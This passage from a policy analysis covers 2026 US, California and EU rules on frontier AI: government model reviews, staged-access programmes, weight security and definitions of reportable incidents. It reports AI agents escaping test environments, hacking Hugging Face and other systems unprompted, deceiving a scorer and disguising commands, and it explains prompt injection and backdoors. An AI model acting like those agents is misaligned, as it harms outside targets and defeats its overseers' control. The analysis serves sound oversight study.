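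An agency looking for flaws to patch has good reason to keep its findings secret, at least for a time, but a legislature needs to see those findings to act on them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a rival bill, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

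Neither group gains much protection against break-ins during training and testing, because the government has asked for access to models that are nearly ready for release. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, so an access window counted back from a planned release would not have covered it. The government's cyber capability benchmark tests only the model, so it would not have revealed the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online.

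Axios' sources described a provision that might help, under which "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If so, it would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model for up to a month, but the review would not cover the earlier months of training and testing.

### Whether companies can refuse

Critics with different politics argue that the review is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case, based on what happened to two companies in June and July.

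On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and in practice took both models off the market. According to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the government let undisclosed trusted partners use the models before it lifted the controls on 30 June. De Mooy writes that the shutdown lasted 19 days and that Anthropic's customers had no warning.

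OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead it released a limited preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

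The think tank concludes that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. Commentators on the right had reached much the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system an involuntary preapproval regime on the day of OpenAI's preview, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan it was "de facto licensing". Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

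The administration rejects the label of regulation, and its formal answer is section 3(c). White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the New York Times that the order was a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security" (quoted by IAPP). At the end of September, the vice president again said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

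This reply describes the order accurately. Section 3 contains no penalties, and a company that declined the review would not break any rule in it. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta* (Hale, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed a testing agreement in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to do so. But the reply does not address the critics' main point, that the compulsion comes from the government's other powers. OpenAI agreed to a "request" two weeks after the government used export controls to shut down a competitor's product, and those controls did not depend on the order.

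The two episodes show that a leading developer of closed models had little practical freedom to refuse a review in the summer of 2026. Both took place before the agencies finished the framework, so they reflect how officials acted without agreed rules. They do not show what would happen to a company that refused a review and released its model anyway. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

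For such a developer, an informal system may be worse than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally state the criteria, set a deadline, and require written reasons that the applicant could challenge in court. De Mooy found none of these in the GPT-5.6 case, where it was unclear when the review period had started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. She proposes that a model should be free for release when the period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. The security agencies would lose little, since they could still stop a dangerous model, but they would have to do so openly.

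The delays could also slow innovation and help Chinese competitors, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned at the end of June about limits on American releases. Trump gave this risk as his reason for withdrawing the May draft.

### The White House accord of 29 September

After the summer's incidents, Trump chose a promise from the companies over new rules. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures, with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department and attended the August meeting. The smaller American developers and the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models did not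 sign either.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the commitments. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
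2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The first layer covers more than the executive order because it includes training and risks other than cyberattack. It also addresses the kind of failure that three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had recently disclosed. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service during a test in which the same contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment.

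Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Courts generally do not enforce moral obligations, and his phrase suggests that the parties did not intend the accord to be a legally binding contract. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If a signatory never appointed an auditor, the government could complain publicly but could not fine it for breaking the accord.

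The commitments could still acquire legal force in other ways. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had all four layers might be liable for a misleading statement. A claimant in a negligence case could cite the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care. More directly, if a signatory wrote the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General could enforce them.

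The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and the signatories already disagree with the White House about how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are meant to prevent that, but they depend on executives and directors acting on what their staff tell them.

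## Limits on who may use a powerful model

The "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 come from staged release, a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted before Trump signed the order. In a staged release, a developer first gives a model only to selected organisations, which use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The developer later widens access, but checks who the users are and blocks the most dangerous uses.

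### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders access to Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and said it would later charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The second group of partners was three times as large as the first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

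| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests blocked |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Enterprise customers, through a code scanner that returns only findings and suggested fixes |
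| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Security teams that qualify for one of three access tiers |
| Late November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations |

In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. It released Fable 5 a week later. When a user asks Fable 5 about a blocked subject, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

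These blocks are imperfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets round a model's safeguards. The company therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and study misuse, which some customers dislike.

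The August stage restricts what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. With the scanner, a customer selects some of its own code for Mythos 5 to read and receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and proposed fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an attack, and a person must approve each patch. Anthropic is also helping security companies build the model into their products in the same way.

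Glasswing's members are now moving into the "Specialized Access" tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so vetted organisations get the same capabilities with fewer blocks. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

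OpenAI began with a wider group of users than Anthropic. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests, and offered it to people who pass identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when Anthropic's programme had about 50 organisations. OpenAI lists US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the participants.

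OpenAI's rules for the programme still prohibit verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or running destructive or unauthorised tests. The company also monitors use, because an identity check establishes who opened an account but not what that person will do with it. The check also cannot rule out a stolen login, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used publicly exposed credentials they had found.

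The two approaches have since converged. Anthropic now runs a tiered verification programme, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, at the government's request. OpenAI has also continued to make special models for security work, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's November comparison of models.

### The government's part in choosing partners

Executive Order 14409 gives officials two ways to influence who gets early access. Under the voluntary framework, developers can work with the government to select trusted partners. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to help public authorities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The same help is meant for organisations that run critical infrastructure, among them small utilities, hospitals in rural areas and community banks. Few of these hospitals,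 banks and utilities could match the security staff of Glasswing's launch partners.

Officials used a stronger power in June, when they imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive's ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to the company, the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

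When the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. Weeks earlier, it had announced new partners in more than 15 countries. Nationality is a crude test for a programme meant to protect software used across borders, since a flaw in an operating system affects hospitals in Germany as well as in Ohio. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

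Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", with a focus on critical infrastructure. The published material does not show whether officials can veto a partner or only suggest one.

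### From discovery to patch

A model that finds thousands of software flaws creates a backlog, because someone must confirm that each flaw is real, tell the software's maker privately, wait for a patch and get users to install it. The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to organise this work. The administration announced it on 14 July, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in reports. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War.

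Suppose a bank's security team scans a free software library and finds a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the bank's servers. If the team uses the clearinghouse, the report should take this route:

1. The team submits the flaw through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. Automated tools, some using AI, merge duplicate reports, check the finding and rank its urgency.
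3. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center contact the library's maintainers in confidence.
4. The maintainers write and test a patch.
5. The clearinghouse helps distribute the patch and tells agencies, software suppliers and infrastructure operators how urgent it is.

The AI and cybersecurity coordination group also tries to stop several participants from scanning the same software. It includes developers of open-source AI models, whom National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not name, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

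Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will probably still report flaws directly to the software's maker. Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch saw the most value in the last step, because the government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting. They had less confidence in the middle of the process. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the coordination centre had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the Treasury to do a job that Congress had given to CISA.

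Delay is dangerous because attackers are fast. Mandiant, a security company, found in March that working attacks appeared on average seven days before patches. Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. A 2015 law protects companies that share cybersecurity information from some lawsuits and regulatory action, but in early September the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

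### Protecting the weights

Identity checks, blocks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights escapes all of them. California and the European Union therefore both address theft, but in different ways.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's published safety framework to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not require encryption, staff vetting or any other specific measure, so a company could comply with a modest plan if it carried the plan out. Because the frameworks are published, customers, researchers and legislators can compare companies' plans, except for any redacted details.

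The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains this requirement in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

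A signatory states which attackers its defences should stop, including outside criminals and its own staff, and adopts the code's listed measures or others that achieve the same goals. The listed measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypting stored copies, limiting who can access them, and having outsiders test the defences. The code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out, and recommends sandboxes to prevent this. The escapes of 2026 make that precaution look less speculative than it did when the code was published.

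The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but each time another company releases a stronger open-weight model, the commitment protects fewer models.

### Open-weight models and the House chairs' report

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can no longer release the model in stages, because there is no way to check who uses it, monitor those users or withdraw it. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

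On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Their staff spent seven months on it and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The report finds that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

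Its most important evidence on access controls concerns Zhipu, a Chinese developer subject to US export restrictions. In September an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, but Zhipu matched Mythos Preview on this one skill in about three months. The claim comes from a competitor, though NIST separately called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. The chairs add that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

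They also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. American trusted-access programmes don't control access to DeepSeek's models, so they could not have kept this one from the attacker.

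The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for establishing where a model came from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
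- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The report also calls for sharing information on threats and penalising developers that collect American models' outputs to copy the models' abilities. Most of these measures deal with American dependence on Chinese suppliers. A hospital could learn from a bill of materials that its booking software contains a Chinese model, and a contracting ban would make some companies replace such models. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading the Zhipu model, so the recommendations depend on better defences to counter misuse.

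The chairs do not oppose open weights in general. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees examined whether American organisations must choose between expensive or proprietary domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. It concludes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. Williams's *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) also warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill advancing in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

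Industry makes a similar economic case. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it says lower costs and bring other benefits across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open-weight models can also help with security. Hugging Face relied on one, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to investigate its July breach, and did not have to apply to anyone for access or send its logs elsewhere.

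An American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China and give defenders the same freedom. But if it were as capable as Mythos Preview, criminals could strip its safeguards just as easily. The chairs want a competitive American alternative, but they are also alarmed by freely available cyber capabilities. These positions therefore conflict unless the model's publisher leaves out the most dangerous skills or delays the release until defenders have had time to prepare.

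### Time for defenders, advantages for partners

Anthropic's programme gave defenders some time. In less than two months, its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mythos Preview had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which its maintainers patched before Anthropic announced the programme. If the comparison with Zhipu's model is right, defenders had about five months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

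It is less clear how much they achieved in that time, because finding a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic itself says verification, disclosure and patching are now the bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, which concluded that defenders were likely to be overwhelmed in the near term. Some of the defensive benefit also came from a publicly available model. CyberScoop reports in the same article that users of Claude Security, which then ran on Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

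Admitting so few partners also limits the benefit. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted about 200 partners to Glasswing, or at most 0.1% of that number. Their work reaches further than this share suggests, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects millions of machines outside the programme. But such repairs do little for a water company that runs specialised software no partner maintains.

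Choosing who gets access can also give some companies a commercial advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all launch partners, sell security products. They could work with Mythos Preview and claim free credits, while competitors outside the programme could not. Axios described the AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where access to models had become a source of competitive advantage. Anthropic's August changes widened access by opening the scanner to enterprise customers, but also added to partners' advantage by putting Mythos 5 inside their products. There is still little public evidence of how much business has shifted as a result. A regulator could reduce the risk of favouritism, without telling attackers how to break in, by requiring published admission criteria and reasons for refusals.

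Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Any researcher can test Fable 5.2, but its safeguards block some of the cybersecurity and biology questions that the case for restriction depends on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The two scores come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Researchers without vetted access also cannot repeat the Mythos test.

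In the June shutdown, the government believed a jailbreak was serious enough to justify removing two models, while Anthropic called it trivial. Outsiders could not test either claim because the government had not published its evidence and both models were offline.

Developers give some outsiders access. OpenAI supplied GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US government's testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic let both governments and several private groups attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes for unpatched flaws, which are short codes computed from the written details. The hashes don't reveal the flaws to attackers, but when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that it had those details in April.

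Hashes can verify a claim about a flaw, but verifying a claim about how safely a model behaves requires independent researchers with access to the model and the right to publish. Anthropic said in June that it would give priority to safety testers in later expansions, but did not say how many it would admit. Admitting a few dozen researchers would add little risk of misuse if they accepted the same security conditions that 200 organisations already accept, though the researchers might have to delay publishing details of unpatched flaws.

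## What counts as a reportable incident

Limits on access are of little use once an agent has left its test environment. Governments then depend on someone reporting the breakout, but a developer has to report only events that fit a legal definition. As of 30 November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the definition in the US state laws, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The article adds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

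### The AI as source, the system as target

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, has the widest definitions. It defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which a computer system or information is the target, and a control incident as one in which an AI system is the source.

For cybersecurity incidents, the agencies cite an existing federal definition. An event qualifies if, without lawful authority, it actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or rules on acceptable use.

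A control incident has four elements:

- One or more AI agents take the actions.
- The actions are significant.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight.

An event can meet the definition even if the operator never explicitly banned the behavior, because the operator's policies can be implicit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, its instructions did not mention forms, but Anthropic plainly did not intend a test model to pose as a witness. The definition covers development and testing as well as ordinary use, and it does not require harm to outsiders. OpenAI therefore had a control incident by early July, when its agents compromised the company's own package store, days before they attacked Hugging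 Face.

The two categories overlap whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission or direction. But some control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without authority.

An instruction from an attacker changes the classification. Suppose a company's agent is comparing suppliers' prices online. An attacker has hidden an instruction on one supplier's page for any AI agent to email the files in its working folder to an outside address, and the agent obeys. This is called prompt injection. The agent has broken its operator's limits, but because an adversary directed it, the agencies treat the action as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. In the supplier example,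 the company still has a cybersecurity incident because the attacker has taken its files.

The distinction is useful because the two failures need different fixes. After a prompt injection, engineers can filter what the agent reads and limit what it can send. If nobody directed the agent, they have to examine how the developer trained it and what its task rewarded. Counting hijacked agents as control incidents would mislead a regulator trying to learn whether models are becoming harder to control.

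Investigators cannot always make this distinction quickly. At first they may see only an outgoing connection, which they cannot classify until they find out what prompted the agent to make it. Agents also give one another orders, as the coordinator among OpenAI's agents did in July. Those orders did not come from OpenAI or an outside attacker, so an agent's action in carrying one out still appears to count as uninstructed.

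The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not result in a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Anthropic, for example, ran cybersecurity tests on machines mistakenly left online, and had a control incident when a model used one of them to break into a real company. Tests in which the model stayed within the exercise were arguably near misses, since the expected barrier to the internet was missing, but looking for damage would not reveal them.

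The agencies also advise companies to set clear criteria and severity scores for both kinds of event, but they list severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, two companies could score the same event differently.

### California's critical safety incident

California's SB 53 defines reportable events mainly by the harm they cause. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
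2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control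 of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

These thresholds produce odd results. If an agent escaped from a test, entered a hospital's network and injured one patient, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control. If the agent instead destroyed $900 million of a company's data and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not be a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. Security officials would want to hear about it on the first day, while they might still trace the copy or warn likely targets.

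The legislature chose this approach knowingly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from before the bill's final passage, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

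The exception for evaluations applies only to deception of the developer, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably would not cover the agents' efforts in July to mislead the scorer.

The law does not exempt unreleased models. The compute threshold applies to them, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use.

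California officials nevertheless said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since the agents had tried to deceive the scorer and had disguised some of their commands.

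The outcome under that clause depends on whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, since hundreds of agents attacked a company without being told to, and a similar attack on a bank or power grid could do far more damage. But the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase. The developer judges this first and has little reason to decide that its own model has become a catastrophic risk.

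### The wider definitions that lawmakers abandoned

New York's and Illinois's laws use essentially the same definition as California's, according to Fischer and Presta, but shorten the deadline. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face happened in February 2027, the developer could be subject to all three laws and still not have to report it.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the harm never happened. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar test, but lawmakers dropped it when they replaced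 the text.

The Hugging Face breach fits this older wording much better, because the agents acted outside their task and OpenAI's controls failed. A company could still have argued that the breach was not reportable because it did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but the fact that nobody was hurt would not have been enough on its own.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

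SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review only the definitions of "frontier developer," "large frontier developer" and "frontier model" each year, so the review will not necessarily correct the definition of "critical safety incident." Legislators would have to take that up themselves. Singer and colleagues list this among California's unfinished tasks, writing that the state will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

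### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act splits the definition and the duty between two articles. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
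- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

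This definition covers much more than California's. It sets no monetary threshold for property damage, so if an agent under test wiped a company's order records and caused €5 million in losses, the provider would probably have to report it in the EU but not in California. Article 3(49) also covers indirect harm and makes no exception for evaluations, but harm must have occurred. Disruption to infrastructure must also be irreversible, which could exclude an attack that shut down a power company's control room for a day before engineers restored it.

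Requiring actual harm before an incident is reportable fits poorly with the purpose of reporting, because authorities then get their warning late. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of reporting as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. That guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, whose providers report under a different article, but the term "serious incident" is the same.

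It is unclear whether a break-in alone counts as a reportable incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, as TNW notes, and OpenAI has signed the code. A signatory therefore has reason to report an intrusion even if a court might later find it caused none of the four harms.

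The code also makes reporting less risky for the company. Signatories recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing" (quoted in Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Without this provision, a company with an ambiguous case would have more reason not to report it.

Commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it, because the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property.

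The Act's wording allows both views. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a break-in that exposes personal data might qualify even if the agent damages nothing. An identical break-in that exposed only software code would qualify only if it counted as serious harm to property. The duty to report would then depend on what the agent happened to find, even though its behaviour and the containment failure were the same in both cases.

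OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on another case. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* concludes that the company may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly.

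Reports conflict on whether OpenAI also filed an incident report about the German wiki. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed the filing. Ten days or slightly more after OpenAI acknowledged the case, Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported it. Both accounts seem to come from the same briefing, where the spokesperson said incident reports were not just a "tick-box" exercise.

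### Four incidents under each definition

In the answers below, only the one about Hugging Face under California law comes from officials. The others are based on the wording of each definition and the known facts. The answers under New York and Illinois law would be the same as California's if those laws were in force.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident | Critical safety incident (California) | Serious incident (EU) |
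|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes: unauthorised access to datasets and credentials | Yes: agents attacked a company outside their task | No, according to officials: no injury or billion-dollar loss. The clause on deception depends on "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed: depends on whether a break-in without physical or lasting damage is enough |
| German wiki | Probably: the posts broke any reasonable rules on acceptable use | Yes: unauthorised communication through an outside site | No: no injury, and no sign of materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not: none of the four harms |
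| Medicare portal | Yes: unauthorised access to non-public files | Yes, unless someone directed the agent into the restricted area | No: no injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | Probably not: no evidence of access to individual records or of serious damage |
| Visa applications | Doubtful: the department's systems stayed secure, so only a breach of rules on use could qualify | Probably: the model left its practice form and contacted a public body. The doubt is whether this was "significant" | No: no injury, and no known deception of Anthropic | No: none of the four harms |

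All four events probably fit the agencies' voluntary definition of a control incident, but none clearly fits a definition that carries a legal duty. The voluntary definition depends on what the agent did, while the legal definitions depend mostly on the resulting damage.

The visa applications show why policymakers might want a definition that does not depend on a security breach. The State Department had no intruder to remove or flaw to patch, but a model under test had dealt with it as a real applicant would, and the model's developer did not notice for months. That is useful evidence about how well companies supervise their agents. Hennis reached a similar conclusion about the wiki, finding that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and chatter on a dormant site fell far short of serious harm to property.

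If OpenAI's review in the Medicare case had found that the model reached patient records, the argument for a serious incident would have been much stronger, at least for a provider whose duties under EU data protection law extended to those records. A developer therefore has to investigate before it knows whether the law applies, and under the harm-based definitions it has no duty to report while it investigates.

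### Models that never reach the market

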